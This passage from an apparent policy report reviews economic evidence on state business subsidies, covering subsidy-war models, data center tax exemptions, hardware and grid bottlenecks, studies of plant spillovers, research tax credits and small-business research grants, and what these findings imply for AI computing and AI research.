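Ferrari and Ossa first asked what each state would do if no other state reacted. On average, a state's best choice would be to cover 9.6 percent of manufacturers' costs, which would raise its residents' real income by 2.2 percent, or $1.2 billion. The other states together would lose $2.9 billion, more than twice what the subsidizing state would gain.

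Ferrari and Ossa then let all the states retaliate until none wanted to change its subsidy, which they compare to a subsidy war. Subsidies would total about $475 billion a year, more than ten times the $45 billion that US states and localities spent in 2015, and real income would fall by an average of 1.1 percent. But removing actual subsidies would raise national welfare by only 0.002 percent. Ferrari and Ossa see no pressing need for a ban, though they advise the federal government to stay alert. The data center exemptions in Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio alone would add between a ninth and a sixth to the 2015 total, a noticeable but small step toward a subsidy war.

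Manufacturers in Ferrari and Ossa's model charge more than their costs, so customers buy less than would be ideal, and any subsidy that lowers prices helps to correct this. For their main results, they assume that a federal subsidy has already corrected it. Without that assumption, the result reverses, and a subsidy war raises real income in every state. The size of the effects also depends on how easily buyers switch between one manufacturer's goods and another's. Across the range of estimates for this that trade economists consider reasonable, a state's gain from subsidizing alone runs from 1.1 to 6.7 percent.

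The model also makes the harm from subsidies look smaller by assuming that all households own an equal share of the country's capital, so money that a state pays to companies flows back to the public. Share ownership is actually far more concentrated. The model covers only manufacturing, and its main mechanism, which depends on shipping costs, fits data centers poorly. Having servers in Georgia doesn't make AI cheaper for a family in Atlanta, since sending data over fiber costs very little. A state can still gain from hosting data centers through tax revenue or a larger pool of skilled workers, but the model is little help in estimating how much.

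### When subsidies could add computing nationally

Neither model can show whether subsidies increase total investment in the country, because in Slattery's model every company builds somewhere in the United States, and in Ferrari and Ossa's the national supply of workers and capital is fixed. The models can show whether subsidies put projects in better places, but not whether they lead to more AI.

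In a state with a 7 percent sales tax, a data center that costs $100 million before tax, including $70 million of equipment, would owe $4.9 million in tax on the equipment. Lifting the tax cuts the total cost by about 5 percent. Suppose that every state lifts it at once and that buyers want 1.5 percent more computing for each 1 percent fall in its price. If suppliers deliver e percent more for each 1 percent rise in the price they receive, the amount of computing rises by 5 percent × 1.5e ÷ (1.5 + e).

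| How supply responds to a 1 percent rise in price | Extra computing | Share of the tax cut that goes to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers deliver any amount at today's price | 7.5 percent | None |
| 1 percent more | 3 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.2 percent more | 0.9 percent | 88 percent |
| No more at all | None | All of it |

The tax cut and buyers' demand are the same in every row. If suppliers can't deliver more equipment, buyers bid up its price until the whole tax saving goes to the sellers.

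If a single state removed the tax on its own, its result would be close to the top row even if the bottom row were true of the whole country. Purchases in one state are too small to move the price of chips, so companies would put more of a fixed national supply there. The increase in that state would be 7.5 percent or more, and all of it could have moved from other states.

### Researchers' pay

Goolsbee (1998) applied this reasoning to research subsidies in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists hardly changes in the short run because training one takes years. When the government pays for more research, laboratories compete for the same people, and a good part of the money becomes higher pay.

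Goolsbee used survey data on the pay of scientific staff and found that federal research spending raised wages significantly, above all in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Studies that measure a subsidy's success by how much research spending rises count those raises as extra research. Goolsbee estimated that their results may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that about a quarter to a third of the measured increase was higher pay. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay their scientists more, which presumably crowded out some of their research.

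A state that subsidizes AI research draws on a national pool of researchers, and people who can develop advanced models are probably scarcer than physicists were in the 1990s. One state's program may be too small to raise pay across the country, in which case it is more likely to move research from other states, as in Wilson's study of research tax credits. If many states start such programs at once, Goolsbee's argument that subsidies raise researchers' pay applies to their combined effect.

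### Chips, memory and grid connections

Hardware is also hard to get in 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips is scarce and will probably stay so until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough are planning their own gas plants. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's findings, says that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of power generation at data center sites, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction.

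The IEA's forecast suggests that money is not the main thing holding data centers back, and it is perhaps better evidence of this than any single shortage. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 percent in 2026. Its central projection for data centers' electricity use in 2030, 950 terawatt-hours, is still close to the one it made in 2025. If hundreds of billions of dollars in extra spending barely change the projection, a 5 percent tax cut is unlikely to change it much. The comparison is rough, because some of that spending buys more expensive and more efficient chips.

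The November forecast was similar. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the expected doubling and the strain on grids. The IEA's slide deck *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the bottlenecks to building data centers: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging.

Manufacturers sell chips and memory worldwide, so American tax breaks could draw servers from other countries. This would increase computing capacity in the United States but not worldwide. Grid connections can't be imported, so where projects are already waiting for power, a subsidy mostly changes which project gets connected first.

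For the same reason, a project's location could affect national capacity. A subsidy that moved a data center from a crowded grid to one with spare power would free a connection for another project, and the country could end up with both. Existing exemptions aren't designed to do this, and companies already have a strong reason to build where they can connect quickly.

Subsidies that make computing cheaper may still not benefit the public. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a company that provides a large AI model and two competing firms that adapt it with their own data to sell to customers. Subsidizing the computing leaves customers better off only when the costs of computing and of preparing the data are fairly low. The model doesn't show whether today's prices are low enough, but a shortage of computing makes that less likely. As computing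 gets cheaper, subsidies that did nothing for customers may start to help them.

### The reply that supply will grow

Shortages ease over time because high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand and higher pay draws more students into a field. A response of 0.2 percent this year could therefore be 1 percent or more in five years. On this view, subsidies that mostly raise prices today also pay for the factories and training that will relieve the shortage. The IEA expects investment in energy equipment and chip manufacturing to ease the bottlenecks, and says that electricity demand from data centers could exceed its central projection after 2030.

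Lead times are one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines, according to the newsletter. The IEA's slides show the bottlenecks, including grid connections and new transmission lines, on a scale that runs to six years. Many exemptions last much longer, and Amazon's agreement with Ohio runs for 40 years. A tax break that adds almost no computing capacity nationally in 2026 could therefore add some in the 2030s.

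The reply is right about supply but weaker as a defense of the exemptions. Manufacturers are cautious about building new factories despite strong demand, according to the newsletter. The revenue that Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio gave up in a recent year equals at most about 2 percent of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. If $400 billion of spending hasn't persuaded turbine makers to build many new plants, the extra demand from the exemptions is unlikely to. A state that wants more computing in the country would probably do more by paying for what is scarce, such as transmission lines or training for researchers, than by cutting the price of servers that companies are already struggling to buy.

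## Natural experiments on company deals and research tax credits

States often justify a company deal by saying the new plant will benefit others nearby. Its workers may take their skills to other employers, and local firms may learn better ways of working from its managers. Slattery's auction model can't test this claim, because it estimates a project's value from what states are willing to pay. To measure the benefit directly, economists need to estimate what would have happened without the plant, and they have mostly done this by comparing the winning county with the one that nearly won.

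### The county that came second

Companies build where they expect to do well, so comparing a county that won a factory with an average county could credit the factory with growth that was coming anyway. In *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010) instead compared winning counties with the runners-up. They found these in "Million Dollar Plants", a feature in the magazine *Site Selection* that named the county a company had chosen and usually one or two it had narrowly rejected. BMW, for example, considered 250 sites for a new factory and cut the list to 20 US counties, then to Greenville-Spartanburg in South Carolina and Omaha in Nebraska. In 1992 it chose South Carolina, where state and local governments offered about $115 million. Omaha is then used to estimate what would have happened in Greenville-Spartanburg without BMW.

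Greenstone and colleagues wanted to know whether a new plant made a county's existing factories more productive. Using confidential census records, they followed factories in 47 winning and 73 losing counties, leaving out the new plant and all others with the same owner. In simplified form, they estimated:

ln(output) = β × ln(inputs) + θ × (winning county, after the opening) + controls

The inputs are labor hours, buildings, machinery and materials. The controls account for permanent differences between factories, industry-wide shocks in a given year, and differences between contests. With these controls, θ is roughly the percentage by which factories in the winning county came to produce more than those in the losing county from the same inputs.

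Productivity moved similarly in both groups in the seven years before the opening. Afterwards, it was 4.8 percent higher on average in the winning counties than in the other group. In a version of the model that lets the gap widen over time, the gap reached about 12 percent after five years, worth about $430 million of extra output a year in the average winning county.

Results varied widely around the average. Of the 45 contests for which Greenstone and colleagues could publish separate results, 27 showed a gain. Thirteen of the gains and nine of the losses were statistically significant. Greenstone and colleagues point out that this variation could make bidding useful, since the counties with the most to gain would bid the most. But officials would need to know in advance which plants will help, and the researchers could not reliably predict this from a plant's size, industry or foreign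 ownership.

The gains were largest for factories in industries that often exchange workers with the new plant's industry or use similar technology. Buying from the new plant or selling to it made little difference. Wages rose too, so profits grew by less than productivity.

These figures measure the effect of a plant, not the effect of a subsidy. If BMW would have gone to South Carolina without incentives, the incentives caused none of the gain. The design also assumes that each plant would otherwise have opened in the runner-up county. In the earlier accounting, this means that d, the share of attracted investment that would have gone to another state, is close to 1. The winning county may well gain, but the runner-up misses a similar gain.

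### Were the runners-up real?

Patrick (2013), in *Identifying the Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities*, searched documents from the time to check whether the magazine had named the right counties. For BMW, these documents suggest that the company wanted a site on the eastern seaboard and was focusing on South Carolina. Nebraska's offer helped raise South Carolina's bid from $35 million to $150 million. BMW's second choice was more likely Anderson, also in South Carolina.

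Patrick then checked the last ten contests in the list from which Greenstone and colleagues drew their cases. The documents were enough to identify the true runner-up in nine of them, and the list was right in two of those nine. Over a third of the "losing" counties on the full list were places where the company was closing an existing operation. Everest & Jennings, for example, left Ventura, California, for St. Louis because it was losing money in California. A county that a company is leaving is a poor guide to how the winner would have fared without the new plant. This matters more because the winners' lead in the original study came mainly from productivity continuing to fall in the losing counties while it leveled off in the winning ones.

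As an alternative, Patrick matched each winner with counties 50 to 100 miles away that had resembled it three years before the announcement in population, highways, distance to a city, earnings and mix of industries. The two comparisons give different results for the same winning counties.

| Change in winning counties | Against the magazine's runners-up | Against similar counties nearby |
|---|---|---|
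| Number of factories | Up 7 percent | No clear change |
| Manufacturing output, including the new plant | Up 21 percent | Up 10 to 13 percent |
| Earnings per worker | No clear change | Up about 3 percent |
| Local government debt | Up 23 percent | Up 21 to 25 percent |

The new plant alone accounted for at least 9 percent of a winning county's manufacturing output, so an increase of 10 to 13 percent leaves little growth for other producers. Patrick concluded that the spillover was nearer 3 percent than 12. The growth did not pay for itself in either comparison. Local governments borrowed more and had no apparent surplus to return through lower taxes or better services. The published article, *Identifying The Local Economic Development Effects Of Million Dollar Facilities*, reports the same result for public finances, and its placebo tests suggest that the nearby counties are the better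 comparison.

Matched counties can look alike in census tables and still differ in something a company cares about. Patrick also had only county totals, which can't separate the new plant from its neighbors as factory records can. The comparison counties may also have shared in the gain, which would make it look too small. Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers*, found a weaker effect that extends to 100 miles from a new plant. Shared gains are probably a minor problem, since Patrick got similar results with comparison counties 100 to 250 miles away.

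The estimates also differ less than "3 or 12" suggests. The 12 percent comes from the model in which the gap keeps growing. The simpler version gave 4.8 percent, and Giroud and colleagues got about 4 percent from the same 47 openings. An average gain of 3 to 5 percent fits most of this evidence, though it would be unwise to expect that from any particular plant.

Giroud and colleagues also found that when a company had one factory near a new plant, its other factories became more productive too, even hundreds of miles away, and the effect did not fade with distance. They interpret this as companies sharing what they learn among their factories. Local studies therefore miss part of what a new plant adds to the country. But a subsidy that only moves the plant mostly changes which companies learn from it. In the researchers' simulations, the country gains most when a plant opens in an already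 well-developed region, because companies there have more factories elsewhere. By that measure, a subsidy that draws a plant away from such a region could reduce the national gain, even if the plant does more for the place that gets it.

### What 543 subsidized deals brought

The plants from the magazine opened in the 1980s and early 1990s. *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) used newer deals, which Slattery had collected for the auction study. Slattery started with every subsidy above $5 million in a database kept by Good Jobs First, dropped entries that mentioned no expansion, relocation or special incentive, and added deals reported in *Site Selection*. Slattery also searched press releases and news articles for the promised jobs and the runner-up. The final dataset has 543 deals from 2002 to 2017, worth $96 billion in total.

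The average deal gave a company $178 million over ten years in return for about 1,500 promised jobs, or roughly $120,000 a job. A tenth of the deals cost less than $13,300 a job, and another tenth cost more than $1 million. The cost per job depends heavily on the industry.

| Industry | Deals | Average subsidy | Jobs promised | Subsidy per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturing | 56 | $294 million | 2,768 | $106,000 |
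| Aerospace manufacturing | 31 | $586 million | 2,734 | $214,000 |
| Financial activities | 25 | $92 million | 2,652 | $35,000 |
| Scientific research services | 22 | $114 million | 518 | $219,000 |
| Basic chemicals | 18 | $187 million | 196 | $957,000 |

Negotiated subsidies go mainly to large companies. More than 30 percent of new establishments with over 1,000 employees get one, compared with fewer than 0.2 percent of those with under 250. Poor counties pay the most per job. Counties with average wages below $40,000 paid over $350,000 a job, while those with average wages above $100,000 paid less than $100,000. Income per person is $7,000 higher in winning counties than in the average county, so the poorest places seldom win. Elections also seem to matter. States raised their incentive spending by more than 20 percent in half of the election years when the governor could run again, but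 in only one in five other years.

Slattery and Zidar compared winners with runners-up, as Greenstone and colleagues had. Employment in the company's own broad industry, such as transportation equipment, rose by about 1,100 jobs on average relative to the runner-up, and by about 1,500 in their year-by-year comparison. These gains are close to what the companies promised, so the direct jobs seem to be real. They found no strong evidence of growth in related industries or in the county as a whole. The share of residents in work did not change, and house prices fell by about 4 percent relative to the runner-up, though the drop may continue an earlier trend.

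The finding of "no strong evidence" does not rule out an effect. The average county in the sample had about 280,000 jobs, and the estimate for total employment is consistent with anything from about 12,300 fewer jobs to 8,500 more. If every promised job had created two others, this test could easily have missed them. It does cast doubt on the largest claims, such as the 14,000 jobs that Tennessee officials expected from Volkswagen's 2,000.

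Earlier studies had found wider gains, apparently because they looked at different plants. When Slattery and Zidar applied their method to the plants from those studies, the spillovers reappeared. The earlier studies used unusually large investments, while Slattery and Zidar used unusually large subsidies, and the two groups overlapped less as deals became more common. *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence* (2022), which uses confidential census records, also found little sign that the average heavily subsidized plant makes its neighbors more productive. Twenty years later, though, manufacturing still made up a somewhat larger share of the winning counties' economies.

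New jobs may also go to newcomers. *Who Benefits from Million Dollar Plants?* covers plant openings from 2000 to 2015 and finds higher employment in the plant's industry in winning counties, although the effect took about nine years to appear. People who already lived there were no more likely to have a job than their counterparts in the runner-up county. A deal that looks successful by the number of jobs may therefore have done little for the voters who funded it.

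### How often the subsidy decides the location

None of these comparisons gives b, the but-for share, because they all start from the plant's arrival. Bartik's range of 2 to 25 percent is a judgment based on a review of 30 studies. He thinks better measures of how incentives and taxes affect business costs would make such estimates more precise, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives*.

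Bartik thinks many studies overestimate the effect of subsidies. One common reason is that companies apply for subsidies when they already plan to expand. A study that compares them with companies that did not apply will count that planned growth as an effect of the subsidy. CREC's *Estimating the Influence of Incentives* (2020), a paper from a research group on regional economies, adds that many studies never look at individual decisions and instead infer an incentive's effect by comparing later job growth, often without considering how large the incentive was.

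Simple correlations can mislead in the other direction. Glazer and Kumamoto (2020) found, to their surprise, that companies choosing among finalists favored states offering small incentives. The likely reason is that states with high taxes or a poor location have to offer more and often lose anyway, not that large incentives deter companies.

The price of a job depends heavily on the but-for share, the fraction of promised jobs that would not have come without the subsidy. At $120,000 per promised job, a state pays $480,000 for each job it actually attracts if that share is 25 percent, and $6 million if it is 2 percent. Large negotiated deals may do better than typical incentives. Slattery's auction model implies that subsidies change the location in about half of them, which would put the price at $240,000. These figures count a job taken from another state as a full gain.

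### Neighboring towns and the Kansas City truce

Companies can also seek competing offers from neighboring towns. In New York State, local industrial development agencies can exempt companies from property tax and some other taxes. According to the watchdog group Reinvent Albany (2025), these agencies awarded more than $1.9 billion in exemptions in 2021. In *Race to the bottom?*, Mast (2017) studied the 107 agencies active in 2013, of which 56 served counties and 51 served single towns.

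Towns in trouble may be more likely to set up an agency, so a count of nearby agencies could reflect economic distress as well as competition. Mast avoided this problem by using each town's location within its county. Every county has an agency, so a town near the corner of its county has more agencies within reach than a town in the middle, for reasons unrelated to its economy. One more agency within 25 kilometers raised the chance that at least one business in the town got a tax break from 25 percent to 30 percent, and raised the total value of the breaks by more than half. The effect faded quickly beyond that distance.

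Mast then built a model from these patterns and simulated what would happen if towns could no longer offer tax breaks, or if nobody could. About 85 percent of companies chose the same town in every case. Barring only towns from offering tax breaks cut the total value of exemptions by about 30 percent. *Race to the Bottom?*, the 2020 version of the paper (Mast 2020), reports the same 30 percent cut and also concludes that location hardly changes.

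Bidding between towns changes what a company pays more than where it goes, for two reasons. First, a company would move one kilometer from its preferred spot for a property tax rate 0.16 percentage points lower, so even a full exemption could not move it more than about 18 kilometers. Second, when several towns bid, the company's preferred town usually raises its offer enough to keep it. In a version of the model where poorer towns value a company more, towns gained about $50,000 per company from being able to bid and gave away over $1 million more in exemptions.

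These were mostly small businesses that need to be near their customers, many of them shops and service firms. A data center developer searching several states can choose its location more freely, and Mast warns that the model fits such companies poorly. The model also doesn't allow for tax breaks creating companies that would not otherwise exist, so it can't show any increase in the number of companies nationally.

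The 2019 truce between Kansas and Missouri covers short-distance moves across the state line in the Kansas City area. When a company makes such a move, many of its workers can keep their homes, so the subsidy mostly changes which state collects the taxes. According to Slattery and Zidar, both states rushed to complete large deals just before the truce took effect. They also cite work suggesting that harmonizing taxes within a region can achieve most of the gains of harmonizing them nationwide. Under the truce, the two states can still bid for companies from elsewhere.

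### Tax credits for research

A research tax credit reaches the people who develop AI more directly than a factory deal does. Wilson's "Beggar Thy Neighbor?" (2009), the main study of how such credits affect other states, starts from the user cost of research, meaning what a dollar of research really costs a company after taxes, deductions and credits. Because states changed their tax rules at different times and by different amounts, Wilson could separate the effect of a state's own cost from the effect of its competitors' costs:

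change in a state's research ≈ −2.5 × (change in its own cost) + 2.5 × (change in other states' cost)

The in-state elasticity measures, in percentage terms, how a state's research responds to its own research costs, and the out-of-state elasticity measures how it responds to costs in other states. If one state alone lowers its research costs by 4 percent, research there rises by about 10 percent over several years. If every state does so, the two effects cancel and research stays the same. When one state acts alone, each of the others loses only a little research, which may be why governors don't complain, but together those losses nearly equal the first state's gain.

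Research across the whole country probably responds at least somewhat to its cost. Goolsbee's finding that part of the money becomes higher pay could partly explain a weak response. Wilson's two elasticities also have margins of error, so the results are compatible with some national gain, though probably a small one relative to the movement between states.

Andrew Chang's "Tax Policy Endogeneity" raises a different objection, that states don't adopt tax credits at random. A simple comparison understates a credit's effect if legislators adopt it when local research is weakening, and overstates the effect if they adopt it during a boom. To avoid this bias, Chang used changes in federal corporate tax law, which automatically alter the value of state incentives by different amounts in different states. State legislatures did not choose those changes in response to local conditions.

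With that correction, a 1 percent increase in research tax incentives raised research in the state by 2.8 to 3.8 percent. Without it, the estimate from the same data was only 0.4 to 0.7 percent. States do seem to turn to credits when research is doing badly, and the credits appear to have a larger effect than the uncorrected estimates suggest, at least for the state that grants them.

A larger in-state effect is good for the state, but it helps the case for credits less than it seems to, because it doesn't show where the extra research came from. Subtracting Wilson's out-of-state figure of 2.5 from Chang's in-state figure of around 3.3 wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the national gain. Legislators in neighboring states may also have been reacting to local trends, so the out-of-state figure could be wrong as well, in a direction nobody has established.

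### Star scientists

Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson's 2014 study of biotechnology, "State Incentives for Innovation, Star Scientists and Jobs", followed star scientists, those with the most patents. When a state introduced subsidies for biotech employers, its number of star scientists rose by about 15 percent over three years. A research tax credit that cut the cost of research by 10 percent raised that number by 22 percent.

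Most of the increase came from scientists who moved in, and those already in the state did not become much more productive. Biotech employment grew by a similar proportion, and construction and retail also added jobs. The evidence that nearby states lost scientists was mixed. Some of the gain may have been new to the country, or the losses may have been spread too thinly across other states to show up in any one of them.

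The effects were concentrated in private companies. Moretti and Wilson found little change among university researchers, whose employers don't pay corporate income tax and so have little use for a credit against it.

Their 2017 study, "The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners", counted how many star scientists moved between each pair of states as taxes changed. In the long run, when after-tax pay in one state rises by 1 percent relative to another, the flow of stars from the second to the first rises by about 1.8 percent. The response to corporate tax was similar, at 1.9. These percentages apply only to the people who move, who are few compared with those who stay. If 50 stars a year moved from one state to another, a 1 percent advantage in pay would add about one more.

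Taxes probably caused the moves. Many states tax a company that operates in several places partly according to how much of its payroll is in the state, so hiring a scientist there raises its tax bill. Moretti and Wilson found that corporate tax affected where stars went in those states, but had no effect in states that tax companies based only on where they make their sales, where a scientist's location hardly affects the bill. If corporate tax cuts had merely coincided with good economic times, stars should have moved in both groups of states.

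### What carries over to AI

Factory spillovers are a poor guide to spillovers from data centers. Greenstone and colleagues found the largest gains where workers moved between the new plant and its neighbors, and a large data center may employ only about 50 people. The closest match in the table of deals is basic chemicals, an industry with heavy investment and few jobs, where subsidies cost nearly $1 million per promised job. Data center exemptions also have no named runner-up, since any qualifying company can claim them, so evaluators have had to estimate b by other means.

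Patrick's finding on public finances may transfer even less well to data centers. Winning counties had to spend more as their populations grew, but a data center brings almost no new residents who need schools. It could therefore leave a county with a surplus that a car factory would not, if the county hasn't waived the property tax.

Research on tax credits applies better to AI development, because private AI researchers are well paid, mobile and concentrated in a few places. A state that cuts taxes on AI research can expect to attract some of them, but most would probably come from laboratories in other states. If researchers learn from one another, scattering them could even reduce what the country produces. Slattery and Zidar cite work suggesting that the United States may get more innovation from a technology company that stays in San Francisco than from one that moves to Columbus, Ohio,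 even if Ohio gains from the move.

A state can still add to the national total by recruiting from abroad or by keeping someone in research who would have left it. Wilson's data and Moretti and Wilson's state-to-state flows would capture little of either effect. Biotech is also an imperfect model for AI, because an AI company spends a large share of its research budget on computing, and its servers can be in a different state from its staff. A credit for salaries might move the researchers without moving the computers.

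The biotech results suggest that a credit against corporate tax would hardly affect university laboratories, which do much of the safety and ethics research that states might want to support. A state that wants that work would have to fund it directly, through grants, research positions or computing time.

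## Research grants, loans and matching funds

A research tax credit goes to every company that qualifies, so economists who study one have to look to other states for a comparison. Grant and loan programs create their own comparison group, because reviewers score the applications and the state has a list of companies that applied but weren't funded when the money ran out. For company deals, the closest equivalent is a magazine's account of which county was the runner-up for the project.

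### Winners and near misses

Economists often judge a program by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would make the program look more effective than it is, because reviewers try to pick the companies most likely to succeed. Suppose a state can afford 20 loans, and the twentieth application scored 71 out of 100 while the twenty-first scored 70. The one-point gap may reflect little more than which reviewers read which file. If companies just above the cutoff go on to do much better than those just below it, the loan is the most likely reason.

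Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, they estimate:

outcome = τ × (score at or above the cutoff) + smooth trend in the score + controls

The smooth trend reflects the tendency of better-rated companies to do better, and τ measures any jump at the cutoff. If survival rises gradually from 40 to 50 percent as scores approach the cutoff and then jumps to 65 percent just past it, τ is 15 percentage points.

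Zhao and Ziedonis (2014), in *Regression Discontinuity Design (RDD) & the Michigan R&D Loan Program*, set out the conditions for fairly comparing companies on either side of the funding cutoff. Applicants must be unable to manipulate their scores to cross the cutoff, and officials must not move it to favor a particular applicant. Crossing the cutoff must sharply change a company's chance of getting money. Companies on either side must otherwise be alike, including in ways nobody recorded.

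Even a fair comparison covers only companies near the cutoff. Companies with the highest scores might have found investors anyway, so the but-for share for the whole program could be lower. Also, if a funded company wins customers or engineers from a rejected one, τ includes the rejected company's loss as part of the program's gain. The comparison of Chattanooga with Huntsville had the same weakness.

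### Michigan's loans to startups

Between 2002 and 2008, Michigan ran competitions for research loans to young technology companies. The typical applicant was a four-year-old life science company, and the typical award was a $1 million loan with three years to repay, plus some support services. The state fixed the amount of money in advance and outside reviewers scored the applications, which made it harder for anyone to manipulate the cutoff.

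Ziedonis (2016), in *Can We Learn More from State-Level Innovation & Entrepreneurship Programs?*, reports results for 297 proposals from 241 startups. Of these, 154 reached the second round, reviewers recommended 88 for funding, and 64 received it. Applicants near the cutoff looked similar beforehand, and Zhao and Ziedonis found no sign of score manipulation.

Among these near-cutoff companies, a loan raised the likelihood of surviving six years by about 20 percent. It also helped companies raise more money afterwards, mainly from venture capital funds rather than federal awards. Loans mattered most to companies that outside investors would have found hard to judge, namely the youngest, those with no earlier outside money, and those a long drive from the state's innovation hub.

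The loans had no detectable effect on patents. Ziedonis wonders whether the mix of industries explains this, or whether someone else, such as a university, owned the inventions. A modest effect could also have gone undetected in such a small sample. Zhao and Ziedonis had no reliable yearly data on the companies' research spending, sales or employment, so the study can't show whether the loans replaced money the startups would have spent on research themselves.

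It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit was new to the country rather than moved from other states. Zhao and Ziedonis measured survival using Michigan's business registry, so a loan that persuaded a company to stay in the state could look like a loan that saved it. State officials commonly worry that young companies leave when they start to grow. A venture fund that backed a Michigan startup might otherwise have backed one in Boston. Startups in California, Massachusetts and New York received 52 percent of US venture capital in 1995 and 75 percent in 2014, so Michigan had reason to want a larger share, whether or not the total grew.

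### A federal benchmark for early grants

The best evidence on small research grants comes from the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which many states have copied or topped up. It requires large federal agencies to set aside part of their outside research budgets for companies with fewer than 500 employees. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, put the share at 3.2 percent and the total at nearly $3.5 billion a year. A company first competes for a Phase I award, worth up to about $300,000 in 2024, to show that an idea can work. Winners can then compete for a Phase II award, worth up to about $2 million.

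*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied the cutoff method to companies that Energy Department officials had ranked when they applied to the department's version of the program. A Phase I award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and substantially increased its patents and revenue. The effects were larger for companies that were short of money. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the chance of raising venture capital was 19 percent with an award and 10 percent without one. A later report for the department (Howell, 2019) used rankings from 1995 to 2013.

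An award might help because it pays for work, or because investors take it as a sign that experts thought well of the company. Howell concluded that the money mattered because it let companies build prototypes. Santoleri et al. reached a similar conclusion from a European program, in which companies that received an official mark of quality but no funding did not perform better. Michigan's loans helped most when investors knew little about a company. Given these findings, the simplest explanation is that such companies had nowhere else to get the money, though Michigan's extra services may also have helped.

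The larger Phase II awards did much less. Howell reports in a summary of her own research for NBER, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, that they had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 percent of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, which Howell interprets as adverse selection, with the most promising companies less inclined to apply.

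Early awards don't always work either. A 2025 study of defense awards by Howell and others, cited by Myers and colleagues, used the same cutoff method and found no effect for the conventional kind, in which the agency specifies what it wants. The doubling of venture capital is a good benchmark for what a small grant can do, but other programs may fall well short of it.

### When grants replace private money

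Suppose a company plans to spend $500,000 of its own money on research and then wins a $100,000 grant. If it still spends the $500,000, total research spending rises to $600,000. If it cuts its own spending to $400,000, the total stays at $500,000 and the grant has in effect gone to the owners, which economists call full crowding-out. A company with an idea but no money has no research spending for a grant to displace.

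Wallsten (2000) found that each dollar awarded by the SBIR program replaced a dollar of the company's own research money. Companies that were larger and did more research won more awards, so a simple correlation would make the awards look productive. Wallsten accounted for this by modeling awards and research spending together. The awards didn't increase employment.

That result and Howell's can both be right because they come from different kinds of companies. Wallsten's were publicly traded, so they could raise money by selling shares and had research budgets to cut. Many of Howell's applicants were small startups, and those with the least money gained the most. A grant is largely windfall if the company could have paid for the project itself, but otherwise it largely funds new research, at least for that company.

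The size of the award may matter as well. The Energy Department's SBIR program has spent about $580 million on Phase I and $1.87 billion on Phase II since 2000, according to the *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* of the National Academies' review of the program. About three quarters of the money went to Phase II, where Howell found little effect. The average effect per dollar could therefore be small even if the first $100,000 or so made a large difference to a company.

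The studies also used different methods. Howell compared grant winners with rejected applicants that had ranked almost as high, while Wallsten used a statistical model to separate the effect of awards from the kind of company that wins them. Howell's method requires fewer assumptions, so its result deserves more weight for young companies. It provides little evidence about established companies, and Wallsten's finding is still a reason to be wary of giving grants to them.

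An article in *Regulation*, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that agencies that choose the most commercially promising proposals will tend to fund projects companies would have paid for themselves. The resulting products make good success stories, so officials can easily miss that the subsidy may not have caused them. Michigan's results suggest it is better to favor good proposals from companies that have not yet attracted outside money.

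Myers and colleagues report that the economist Josh Lerner found in 2000 that SBIR winners grew faster than similar companies over ten years, but mostly in regions with a lot of venture capital. Lerner matched companies on visible characteristics, which is weaker evidence than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff. Still, a prototype is worth less where nobody will fund the next step, so some of the regions that most want small grants may benefit least from them.

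### State money on top of federal awards

A state can add money to awards that federal agencies have already made instead of running its own competition. Kentucky and North Carolina did this for companies that won SBIR Phase I awards. The states hoped that the extra money would help the companies reach Phase II and bring in more federal research money.

Promoters of these programs report high returns. According to *Cities Launch SBIR Matching Grant Programs*, about 60 percent of North Carolina's recipients went on to win Phase II awards, and recipients attracted more than $514 million in later investment, nearly 30 times what the state had spent. Kentucky reported $4.78 of federal or private capital for each state dollar. None of these figures has a comparison group. The Energy Department made about 43 Phase II awards for every 100 in Phase I, so presumably many of North Carolina's winners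 would have won theirs without state money.

*Approximating Exogenous Variation in R&D* (Lanahan and Feldman, 2018) compared federal award projects from 2002 to 2010 in Kentucky and North Carolina with those in neighboring states that offered no match. During the recession, Phase II awards fell in the neighboring states but held roughly steady in Kentucky and North Carolina. The matches mainly helped companies in science and health and those with little earlier success in the program, which fits Howell's finding that money matters most to companies without other sources of funding.

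The comparison is reliable only if companies on both sides of the state line face similar conditions apart from the match, and two states in one recession are weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere. Winning Phase II is also only a step towards an invention. Congress fixes the share of each agency's budget that goes to the program, so a Phase II award won by a company in Kentucky is probably one that a company in another state didn't win. In that case, almost all the award money has just moved from one state to another, and the country gains only if the extra work makes the Kentucky project better than the one it displaced.

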